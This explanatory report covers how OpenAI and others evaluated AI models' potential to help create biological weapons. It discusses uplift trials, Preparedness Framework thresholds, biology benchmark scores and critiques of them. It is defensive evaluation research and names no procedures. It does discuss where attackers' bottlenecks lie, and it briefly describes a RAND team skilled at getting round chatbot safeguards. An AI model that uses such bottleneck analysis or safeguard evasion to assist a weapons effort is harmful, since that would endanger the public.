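# Deep research agents and browsing-enabled reasoning models in biological risk assessment

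## How AI help with biological weapons was measured before browsing agents

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web in many steps, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Before releasing one, a developer may test how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Such testing began before these agents existed, with chatbots that answered from what they had learned in training. Researchers measured how much a chatbot added to an ordinary internet search. In February 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, rated its first deep research agent Medium risk, while warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Internet search, the baseline in earlier studies, was now part of the product being tested.

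### Reasoning models and research agents

The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem before it answers. The system card for o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, describes the training method (OpenAI, 2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and risk ratings. OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The models learn to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they reply. They also learn to refine their approach, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

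A deep research agent uses this ability on the web. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes one such agent, an early version of the o3 model that the company optimised for browsing. Given a question, the model plans its research, sends queries to a search engine, scrolls through pages, and interprets text, images and PDF files. If what it reads exposes a gap or suggests a better search term, it changes its plan and searches again. It can also run small programs to do a calculation or plot a graph. It then combines the findings into a report with links to the pages it used. OpenAI taught the model these skills by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had a single correct answer. For open-ended tasks, a second model graded the result using a rubric, a list of scoring criteria that OpenAI supplied.

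Testers can switch off web access, leaving the bare model, which has to answer from memory. The effect of browsing is the difference between the model's results with and without web access. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. An agent may do much better with browsing and still give little uplift if its user could have found and used the same pages unaided. Uplift may also be large when browsing has almost no effect, because the bare model can already supply the information the user lacks.

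### How a developer assesses biological risk

An assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they would try to make and what obstacles they face. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) distinguishes wider access to known threats from the creation of new ones. OpenAI tested the first because it considered that risk more immediate, and it divided the path to a known threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

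Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. Some are multiple choice, while others ask for long written answers that an expert or another model grades against a rubric. Several try to test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and rarely write down. The main technical problem is contamination, where a score is too high because the model saw or looked up the answers instead of solving the problem. The answers may have been in the model's training text, and an agent can also come across them during the test.

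In expert probing, specialists talk with the model, sometimes for days, and judge its answers. In a human study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system, give both groups the same tasks, and measure uplift as the difference between their scores. For all of these tests, developers prefer a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide the model's knowledge. In its early system cards, OpenAI calls a similar version "pre-mitigation".

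The September 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, which covered two early models of the o1 series, describes how the company turned test results into a risk rating. OpenAI attached risk levels to certain results, which it called indicators. When a result reached or approached an indicator's threshold, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, examined the data further and decided the level, so no single score determined the rating.

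### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for tracking catastrophic risks and limiting what the company may release. It covers four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For CBRN the definitions, in paraphrase, are these:

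| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as textbooks or search engines | Little changes from the status quo |
| Medium | Meaningfully improves the ability of existing experts to create a known threat | Learning gets faster, but experts already have much of the knowledge |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or meaningfully helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat | Access widens greatly; defences against novel threats are weak or absent |
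| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or helps anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention | Access becomes as wide as it can be, or attacks reach an unprecedented scale |

For known threats, a Medium model helps experts, while a High model helps people with only basic training (the framework's example is an introductory undergraduate biology course). An expert who consults a chatbot saves some time or gets a clearer explanation of one variation on a step. There are few such experts, and they already have most of what they need. A person with basic training lacks many of the facts and also doesn't know which sources to trust, what depends on what, or how to notice that something has gone wrong. A model that could supply all this would increase the number of people able to attempt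 an attack, and OpenAI wrote that such a change "requires drastic action". In later documents, the company said that a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. A novice is a person without specialist training in biology, though the exact definition varies by study.

Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing one only if that risk was High or below. It planned to test each model before and after adding safeguards, and to tailor the version without safeguards to the type of misuse being tested so that it came close to the worst case the company knew of. OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative" and said it would refine them with research.

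The scale rates a model Low if it is about as useful as a search engine, and any higher rating requires the model to be more useful than that. Two studies published in January 2024 tried to measure that improvement using human participants.

### Two studies with the internet as the control

The first study came from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 helped people plan an attack. Twelve teams of three researchers, which the study called cells, played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, another also had a chatbot labelled LLM A, and the third had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Each cell had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work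 at most 80 hours. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models, so these were not teams of novices.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails. One cell scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was √(1.25 × 4.50) = 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

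The cells with only the internet averaged 3.52, those with LLM A 3.64 and those with LLM B 2.96. Together, the chatbot cells scored 0.22 points lower than the internet cells, with a p-value of 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a difference of this size. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could assist with, and that their troubling answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet".

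The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the chatbots, because each condition had only four cells and the scores of the internet-only cells alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, a spread six times as large as the measured effect. The cells also used models with their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions and its users went back to Google, while some LLM B users spent much of their time checking its answers. The null result therefore partly reflects refusals and unreliable output, either of which could change in a later model. DailyAI quoted Mouton at the time as allowing that later models might close the knowledge gap that the 2023 models could not.

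Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the finding, because the exercise had examined only the ability to produce a plan.

OpenAI published its own study on 31 January 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, had access only to the internet; the other half also had access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one task for each of the five stages and a rubric for marking the answers. The graders did not know which answers came from people with access to GPT-4. Participants worked alone, in supervised sessions of up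 to five hours, and typically finished in about three.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than the experts without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. Access to the model did not shorten the work, and scores for innovation were low in every group. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although the company noted that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

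The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so these figures cannot prove that experts benefit more than beginners. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one. Refusals, together with a few technical errors, appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and better trained than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to generalise from them. Of the participants in either study, these students were the closest to the people in the framework's definition of High, so the testing was weakest on the question that mattered most for a High rating.

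With 25 people in each arm, the trial could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also pointed out that conventional significance tests are designed to limit false alarms, whereas in a warning system a missed danger may do far more harm. A positive but statistically insignificant difference of 0.88 is poor evidence either that a model helps or that it is safe.

Both trials are now dated because they used models from 2023, but one detail of the OpenAI study is still relevant. For security reasons, GPT-4 ran without any tools, including its browsing tool. OpenAI listed this as a limitation and said that such tools "could non-trivially improve the usefulness" of its models for these tasks.

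### Why o1 and o3-mini received Medium ratings

In September 2024, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group raised the CBRN rating to Medium for the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published in December, reported the same rating for the full o1, and o3-mini also received it on 31 January 2025. OpenAI gave almost identical reasons each time. The models could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat, which met the definition of Medium. They did not enable non-experts, because making such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models "cannot replace". In the o3-mini card, OpenAI changed this to "cannot yet replace".

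The evidence for the first half was fairly strong. Forty-six biology experts compared answers from different models with answers that human experts had written using the internet, drawn from the best three responses to each question. They preferred pre-mitigation o1's answers to the human ones for accuracy in 75% of comparisons, for ease of understanding in 69% and for ease of execution in 80%. Six biologists then used o1 for a week. All six told OpenAI that it had sped up their searching, and two said it had supplied information they would not have found online. Seven others tried o3-mini, and four of them reported both kinds of benefit. Although these impressions come from small groups with no control arm, and the experts also caught both models inventing details, they are consistent with the comparisons.

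Tests of laboratory problem-solving gave a less even picture:

| Test | Human comparison | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Median expert 57%, expert consensus 80% | Above the median, below the consensus | 68% (pre-mitigation) |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice, 350 questions | Average human score (below both models) | 59% | 53% |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers about laboratory protocols | Average expert 38.4% | 33–34% | About 38% |
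| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions about faulty protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54–57% | Below the median | 23% |

The models did best on multiple-choice questions. When asked to explain how to fix a faulty procedure, o3-mini scored little more than half as much as the median scientist, which gives some support to OpenAI's view that the models could not replace laboratory experience. In a separate exercise on novel threats, specialists from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security and the life sciences, tested pre-mitigation o1 on 34 scenarios and rated 22 of them Medium, 12 Low and none High. They found that the model summarised the published literature well but gave no significant uplift in designing something new and feasible.

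The evidence for the second half of the reasoning, that non-experts gain no decisive help, was indirect. OpenAI had an argument about laboratory skills and some scores consistent with it, but none of the ten chemical and biological tests in the o3-mini system card had a novice use the model. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an essay from October 2024, made the same point about o1-preview, arguing that if a model helps trained experts more than Google does, it is still unclear whether it can also help a layperson. OpenAI itself described its results as a lower bound, since better prompting, more tools or weeks of practice might get more out of the same model.

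Web access played only a small part in these evaluations. OpenAI and an outside company, Ranger, gave some models a browser and tested them on tasks a laboratory assistant might do, such as fetching a record from a public database. Success varied widely by task, and OpenAI concluded that models could not yet fully automate such work. The biology section of the o3-mini system card does not compare results on the question sets with and without browsing.

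### The argument that the information is already online

The studies of January 2024 supported the common view at the time that a chatbot adds little danger. The argument for this view has three premises: the dangerous information is already public on the internet, a determined person can get it about as easily without AI, and a chatbot cannot provide what isn't public, especially laboratory skill.

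There is good evidence for the first premise. When OpenAI examined what its participants had searched for, it found that dangerous material was easier to reach than it had expected, and wrote that biorisk information is "relatively easily accessible, even without AI". RAND reached the same conclusion when it compared chatbot answers with information on the web. The exception is tacit knowledge. Gryphon Scientific wrote questions whose answers should be obscure to anyone who has neither tried the procedure nor knows people who have, and the o1 models outscored the median expert on them. This evidence is limited, because the questions were multiple choice and an answer that is hard to find may still be online. But the result does not fit easily with the claim that a model can only repeat what a search would show.

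The second premise is the weak one, because people still have to find, understand and combine the information that is available. RAND's own scores illustrate this. Mouton and colleagues added three unusual teams to their third scenario. Two had little experience of either biology or language models and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards but had no particular background in biology, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen plans. The chat logs and interviews indicated that this team owed its biological score to diligent reading and skilled interpretation of the academic literature, and that its skill with chatbots had not mattered. This evidence is limited because it comes from one team, which worked later than the rest and whose plan missed the final round of scoring, which had lowered the other plans by more than half a point on average.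 Even so, all three teams had the same internet access, so access cannot explain the fourfold difference between the highest and lowest of their scores.

The OpenAI trial supports the same conclusion. Outside the ideation task, very few participants, with or without GPT-4, scored 9 or 10 for accuracy. Experienced biologists with internet access and ample time mostly failed to assemble a complete answer from material that OpenAI considered quick to find online. In two of the five tasks, students needed GPT-4 to match experts who had only the web, which suggests that people who already know the field get more out of the same sources.

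The sceptics' strongest argument concerns laboratory work. RAND cited a terrorism database that recorded 36 biological attacks among 209,706 attacks over fifty years, with a median death toll of zero. If instructions have been online all along and attacks have stayed this rare, something other than information must be holding people back. OpenAI drew the same inference and named access to laboratories and expertise as the likelier bottlenecks.

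The inference limits how much information can matter, but information can still add to the risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the expected harm of a given route to an attack as *N × P × h*: the number of attempts in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. The expected harm added by AI is the sum over all routes with AI, minus the same sum without it. In a route with several necessary steps, *P* is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and then a 1% chance of carrying it out. A tool that doubles the first figure and leaves the second unchanged doubles the overall probability, from 0.2% to 0.4%. The result remains small, as the sceptics expect, and whether the increase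 is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do. Encouragement from a capable assistant might also raise *N*, an effect that neither study of January 2024 could observe. For biology, Anterola and colleagues judged the available evidence too limited to support any numerical threshold.

In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) departed from the institute's earlier study by Mouton and colleagues, arguing that models could already guide motivated users. Newer models explain part of the change, but the researchers also asked different questions. Mouton and colleagues had compared finished plans made with and without a chatbot, whereas Brent and McKelvey examined whether a model can guide someone through the key elements of the task.

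### What changes when the model does the searching

Both trials in January 2024 compared people who searched the internet themselves with people who also had a chatbot. An agent complicates this comparison in several ways.

The most direct consequence of browsing is that a common test for harmlessness, whether a model's answers are already public, stops working. RAND was reassured that the chatbots' answers mirrored what was online. A good research agent's answers mirror the web by design, with a link for each claim. Any harm it does would come from finding, understanding and combining public material for someone who could not have done it alone, which is the same work that set RAND's best team apart from its worst. Checking that each sentence in the agent's report has a public source would not detect that kind of help.

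An agent may also remove some of the extra work that made early chatbots less useful. Users of LLM B complained that they had to verify its answers, and one cell thought the checking cancelled out the benefit. Citations make checking quicker, but they do not make a source reliable, and a novice may be unable to tell a sound protocol from a flawed one even when comparing the two.

If people with an agent do better than people with a search engine, it is also hard to tell why. The cause may be what the model learned in training, its ability to reason, the pages it found, or the hours of tedious reading it spared them. People using GPT-4 without browsing visited fewer web pages than the control group, so the model had already begun to replace searching. To isolate the contribution of the web, a tester has to compare the agent with the same model without browsing, as OpenAI did in some of its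 tests of deep research. But that comparison can measure uplift only if people take part.

The control group is also harder to define. OpenAI disqualified anyone in its internet-only arm who used generative AI, including the AI features built into search engines. In early 2024 this was a reasonable picture of what a person would otherwise have. As search engines come to answer questions with their own models, a study must either enforce an artificial AI-free web or let the control group receive part of the treatment. The January 2024 studies had two arms, one with ordinary search and one with ordinary search plus a model that could not browse. A trial that aims to measure both uplift and the effect of browsing needs at least one more, in which people use an agent.

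## OpenAI's deep research and the "on the cusp" finding of February 2025

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, two days after releasing o3-mini with a Medium rating for biological risk. Deep research ran on an early version of o3 trained for browsing. OpenAI had not yet released o3, which was a more capable reasoning model than o3-mini. The launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), describes a tool that works on a question for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report from hundreds of online sources. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, the model scored 26.6%, against 13.0% for o3-mini at its strongest setting and 9.1% for o1. Only deep research could browse and run code during the test, so its higher score could reflect a better model, better tools or both.

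### A launch without a system card

At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use deep research, with a limit of 100 queries a month. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. The same day, it began to open the tool to $20-a-month Plus subscribers, with a limit of 10 queries a month (Willison, 2025). Team, Edu and Enterprise customers got access on the same terms, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research* (2025).

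Critics objected to the delay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *We're in Deep Research* that OpenAI had released the tool without a system card or an account of red teaming (testers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour), and had not explained why. He thought this went against the spirit of AI companies' commitments at the White House and in Seoul to publish safety information about significant new models. He also quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who wrote that o3-mini was already entering "potentially dangerous territory on some capabilities". Brundage asked whether OpenAI would stop the deployment if later tests produced a High score.

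*OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT*, a repost of the announcement, dates the company's reply to 3 February. OpenAI said it had tested the early o3 model, rated it Medium, and would publish a system card when it widened access to Plus users. Mowshowitz learned that the company ran its risk tests before even a limited release, but thought it had to publish them only when a model reached Plus users, free users or outside developers. He rejected this distinction because anyone could pay $200 and use the tool.

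The complaint is about disclosure more than testing. OpenAI says it rated the model before the launch, and the system card later confirmed the rating. But for three weeks nobody outside the company could examine the evidence, and a high price and a monthly quota do little to protect against the threat the biology tests address, which could come from a single determined user. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had done further human probing and automated testing before broadening the release, so some of the published evidence may date from after the launch.

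### The rating and the warning

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for CBRN because it "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", nearly the same reason it had given for o1 and o3-mini. This time it also warned that several of its biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected models to gain this ability, and so reach High, "in the near future".

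OpenAI issued the warning in connection with deep research, but it applied the warning to its models in the plural and did not attribute the danger to browsing.

A High rating would have required OpenAI to show, before release, that its safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. A warning that High was near created no such requirement, but OpenAI still announced that it was investing more in safeguards and building harder, more realistic tests. It also urged others to prepare for much lower informational barriers, for instance by improving the physical security of materials that could contribute to an attack.

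### Six biology tests

OpenAI reported six main biology tests. It ran them on a pre-mitigation version of the agent and on the released, post-mitigation version. It also varied whether the model could browse. The table gives the best result OpenAI reported for any of these combinations.

| Test | Who wrote it | Questions | Deep research | Earlier models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
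| Long-form biorisk questions | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Written answers, number not stated | Above 20% at every stage | Lower | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting | SecureBio | 350, single choice, with images | 62% | o3-mini 53%, o1 59% | Average about 40% |
| BioLP-Bench | Igor Ivanov | 800, short answer | Above 38.4% | o1 33–34%, o3-mini about 38% | Average expert 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 108, short answer | 28% | o3-mini 23% | Median expert 42%, consensus 54% |
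| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Multiple choice, number not stated | 72% | o3-mini 68% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, consensus 80% |
| WMDP Biology | Academic and industry researchers | 1,520, multiple choice | 90% | o1 and o3-mini 86% | None given |

The long-form questions come closest to what an attacker might ask. They cover the five stages from ideation to release and test for sensitive information, including accurate planning and tacit knowledge. Pre-mitigation o1-preview graded the answers against a rubric, and OpenAI adjusted both the rubric and the grader after comparing the grades with a biosecurity expert's. Pre-mitigation deep research scored above 20% at every stage even without browsing, a clear improvement on earlier models. The released version reliably refused these questions and scored 0% on all the physical steps. OpenAI described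 the test as approaching saturation, meaning that scores are nearly too high to distinguish one model from another. Scores above 20% do not establish this by themselves, and without a human score for comparison it is hard to say how good the answers were.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions designed to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and their colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), and OpenAI used the biology questions. A score of 90% leaves little room for improvement, and the test is easier than one might assume from that score. The analysts Ho and Berg compare many of the questions to a science quiz in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), a critique published by the research institute Epoch AI. The results show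 that the model knows a great deal of biology relevant to weapons, but textbooks also contain this knowledge.

The other four tests concern laboratory work. On the tacit knowledge set, deep research scored above the 80th percentile of the scientists with doctorates who took the test, but below the experts' consensus answers. The multiple-choice format helped it, since recognising the right answer is easier than producing it.

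BioLP-Bench requires short written answers about faulty laboratory procedures. Its 800 questions come from only 11 protocols, which limits their variety. Deep research scored higher than the average expert, as did every OpenAI model from o3-mini onwards. OpenAI considered ProtocolQA, the other troubleshooting test, more diverse and better verified.

That test produced the least alarming result. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, wrote the original multiple-choice version. For each question, it inserted a serious error into a common published protocol and described the failed experiment that results. The test-taker has to say how to fix the protocol. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 questions and recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience to set a human baseline. The best version of deep research solved 28%,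 two-thirds as many as the median scientist.

If the 108 questions are treated as a sample of the problems that might arise in a laboratory, a score of 28% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. OpenAI calculated narrower intervals by resampling the model's attempts at the same questions, which does not account for chance in which questions were included. The company acknowledged that this method can understate the uncertainty. The five-point lead over o3-mini is therefore weak evidence of progress, but the 14-point gap between the model and the median scientist is harder to attribute to chance.

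The models did poorly on ProtocolQA but beat the average expert on BioLP-Bench. Both tests require written answers, so the lack of answer options does not by itself explain the poor ProtocolQA result. The tests also used different protocols, graders and experts, any of which could account for the contrast.

### Why virologists score about 40% on one version and 22% on another

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote the virology questions to test whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, often using an image. Pre-mitigation deep research with browsing scored 62%, 21 points above GPT-4o but only three above o1. Humans average about 40% on these questions. In April 2025 SecureBio published a closely related set as the Virology Capabilities Test. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, even though they could use the internet and answered questions in their own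 specialities.

The main reason for the difference is how the two versions are scored. Each question in OpenAI's version has one right answer to choose from a list. Each question in the published test presents several statements, and a person earns credit only by selecting all the correct ones and no others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virologist judges any single statement correctly 74% of the time and that each question has five statements. The published format gives credit only if she judges all five correctly, which she would do about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). If exactly one statement were right and she only had to pick it, she would succeed about 46% of the time with the same knowledge, assuming she chose at random among the statements that looked right to her, or among all five if none did. Blind guessing would score 20% in the single-choice format and about 3% (1 in 32)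 in the published format.

The format alone could therefore produce a gap of this size, although the two versions also differ slightly in their questions. The 40% baseline is the right comparison for deep research's 62%, which is about one and a half times that human average. Comparing it with 22.1% would make the model's score look almost three times an expert's.

In the published baseline, virologists who could search the web still missed most of the questions, so an ordinary search evidently does not answer them. Ho and Berg regard the Virology Capabilities Test as much more informative about biological risk than WMDP or the set from which ProtocolQA comes, both for this reason and because it targets the practical knowledge needed to work with animal viruses.

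### What the experts found

Signature Science, the firm that had tested o1 for OpenAI, examined the pre-mitigation agent on 31 scenarios for designing novel threats. None reached High or Critical. The specialists saw a meaningful improvement over o1, which they had found good at collecting relevant knowledge. Deep research could connect scattered sources and apply the ideas in a new way, but it still gave no answer that they judged both novel and technically feasible.

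This exercise covers only the part of the High definition about experts and novel threats. The February 2025 warning was about helping novices with known threats, and the 31 scenarios provide almost no evidence about this.

OpenAI put the question about novices to a different group of experts, who had access to both versions of the agent. They concluded that its current capabilities would not "fully" enable the average novice to create a biological threat. This is the card's most direct judgement about novices, but it is weak evidence. The experts relied partly on test results that OpenAI showed them and partly on their own limited use of the model, so their opinion is not an independent check on the scores. They also applied a stricter standard than the threshold does. A tool could give a novice meaningful help while falling well short of fully enabling an attack, so their judgement is compatible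 with the warning and would be even with a High rating.

### From test scores to "on the cusp"

OpenAI published its scores and its conclusion but explained little of how it got from one to the other. The argument that best connects them starts from the claim that a novice lacks knowledge and judgement as well as materials and practice. OpenAI took this view in its framework, and the wide differences between RAND's teams, which had the same internet access, support it.

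The argument also requires the model to have the missing knowledge, and there is good evidence that it does. The WMDP score shows broad factual knowledge, and the long-form answers led OpenAI to conclude that its pre-mitigation models "seem to be able to synthesize biorisk-related information". The released version's refusals do not weaken this step, because OpenAI judges capability on a model without them.

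A plan is of limited use if the experiment fails and the user cannot tell why, so the model must also be able to troubleshoot. Deep research did better than the average human baseline on the virology questions and BioLP-Bench, and better than most experts on tacit knowledge, but it scored well below the median scientist on ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA resembles a novice's situation in one important way, because neither offers a list of possible explanations for the failure. But Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol, and that it is unclear how well artificial errors reflect real ones. A low score on this test is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

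The argument also requires that a novice can use what the model provides, which none of the six tests measured. The questions in each test were already clear and complete, but a novice has to notice a problem, describe it accurately and recognise a bad answer. Early users of deep research gave reasons to doubt that a novice could do this. Mowshowitz described one who tried it in a specialised field he knew well and got a summary that was about 90% coherent and 10% nonsense, which a non-expert could not have told apart. Willison was concerned about omissions, because a reader can check a citation but cannot easily notice a crucial detail that the agent's searches missed. These are anecdotes from ordinary uses of the tool, and models may improve, but a model's expert-level test scores do not show that a novice could catch such errors and omissions.

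Finally, better advice has to make a real difference to whether the attempt succeeds. The same system card shows how much depends on this assumption. Deep research scored 74% on 87 multiple-choice questions that demand expert knowledge of radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI still concluded, from the unclassified information it could use, that the model could not meaningfully assist in developing such weapons, noting that nuclear material and the facilities to process it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. It judged the barriers to entry for biology and chemistry to be the lowest of any catastrophic risk in the category. A score in the seventies therefore supports a warning about biology but not about nuclear weapons because OpenAI believes the physical obstacles differ, and its question sets do not measure those obstacles.

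The forecast that models would soon reach OpenAI's High threshold rests on rising scores. Deep research scored nine points higher than o3-mini on the virology questions, five higher on ProtocolQA, and four higher on both the tacit knowledge and WMDP sets. OpenAI also regards these results as lower bounds. But o3-mini was a small model, and deep research beat o1 by only three points on the virology questions. These modest differences do not explain why OpenAI issued the warning with deep research and not with o1. OpenAI did not publish what score on any biology test would count as High, so outsiders cannot measure how far away the threshold was. "On the cusp" was the company's overall judgement. The tests are far better evidence for its claim that models have much of the relevant knowledge than for its claim that novices could soon act on it.

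### Objections to the tests

Some critics doubted that such scores measured danger at all. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports the common objection that these tests show how well a model repeats information anyone could find on Google. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more accurate threat models and for realistic experiments with clear controls. It advised governments not to rely on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour.

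Ho and Berg made the most detailed case in June 2025, after reviewing how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Four of the six tests in the deep research card appear in their critique, by name or in a related form. About half of OpenAI's biological evaluations at the time were benchmarks, meaning sets of closed questions that a program can grade. Ho and Berg found that models quickly approached the highest possible scores on nearly all the public benchmarks. They argued that a benchmark is much better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret because real work is more complicated than any set of questions.

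They also criticised secrecy. Outsiders cannot judge a test when a company publishes neither the questions nor the rubric, and a company may be tempted to test lightly or report less to avoid delays. OpenAI published neither for its long-form and tacit knowledge sets. There are good reasons to withhold them, because publication could help an attacker, and only unpublished questions are certain to have answers that a web-browsing agent cannot look up. The February statement has some credibility because OpenAI was warning of a danger from its own products, despite the temptation to understate risk.

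The most important objections to the "on the cusp" claim concern physical work. Some sceptics emphasise what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people acquire only by doing experiments. Multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge do not test this skill. Others emphasise infrastructure, since a virology laboratory is expensive to equip and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg also quote Norwood's point that an attacker has to test and revise repeatedly "in the real world".

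Ho and Berg only partly accepted these objections. In their reading, expert virologists do not consider manual skill clearly more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. Li and colleagues had similarly defended knowledge tests in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They argued that automation and outsourcing may reduce the need for equipment and materials, and that some kinds of knowledge help a person overcome the remaining obstacles. Knowledge of a more dangerous agent also increases the expected harm even if every other obstacle remains. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that models enable amateurs, but that the risk is plausible enough to justify precautions.

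### RAND's reply on tacit knowledge

On 12 June 2025, the day before that critique appeared, Brent and McKelvey released the first version of their RAND paper, which disputes the tacit knowledge objection. They argue that safety assessments underestimate the risk by wrongly assuming that a person needs hands-on experience that can't be put into words. Their main example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who, in 2011, carried out complex chemical syntheses to make explosives without formal expertise. They also review attempts to document how scientists construct viruses. They use these cases to derive a list of "elements of success", parts of a technical project that a language model can describe in words.

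Brent and McKelvey then held conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They judged that all three could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, with poliovirus as the test case. None was a reasoning model of the kind behind deep research, and GPT-4o scored 21 points below deep research on SecureBio's questions. If Brent and McKelvey are right, OpenAI's models had passed the novice threshold before the company described them as near it.

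Their evidence supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. The Norwegian case shows that a motivated amateur can learn difficult chemistry from written sources, but it is a single case, chosen because the man succeeded, and people who tried something similar and failed are less likely to be recorded. Biological work also involves living material, and its failures may be harder to see and diagnose. The conversations show that a model can give correct instructions to specialists who know what to ask, but no novice tried to follow those instructions. The paper therefore weakens the claim that tacit knowledge makes AI assistance useless, but it does not establish how often a novice would succeed with that assistance.

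Both papers find the existing benchmarks inadequate, but for opposite reasons. Ho and Berg think high scores may exaggerate the danger, while Brent and McKelvey think the tests miss ways in which a model helps both novices and skilled people. They disagree about whether good instructions, with answers to follow-up questions, can replace laboratory experience. Only experiments in which people do laboratory work can settle this, and Ho and Berg warn that even those could mislead. A trial may overstate a model's benefit if the task is too simple or if it supplies a laboratory that an attacker would have to find, and may understate it if the trial ends too soon or the participants lack an attacker's persistence.

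### Anthropic's warning in the same week

Others shared OpenAI's concern. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, had found that rapid advances on risk benchmarks made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". The finding applied to the whole field and did not name any company's model as close to a particular threshold.

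Anthropic gave a more specific warning on 24 February, the day before OpenAI's card appeared. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the standard it already applied to its models, but wrote in the system card that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter protections of ASL-3. Those protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons, so the ASL-3 threshold is close to OpenAI's High threshold.

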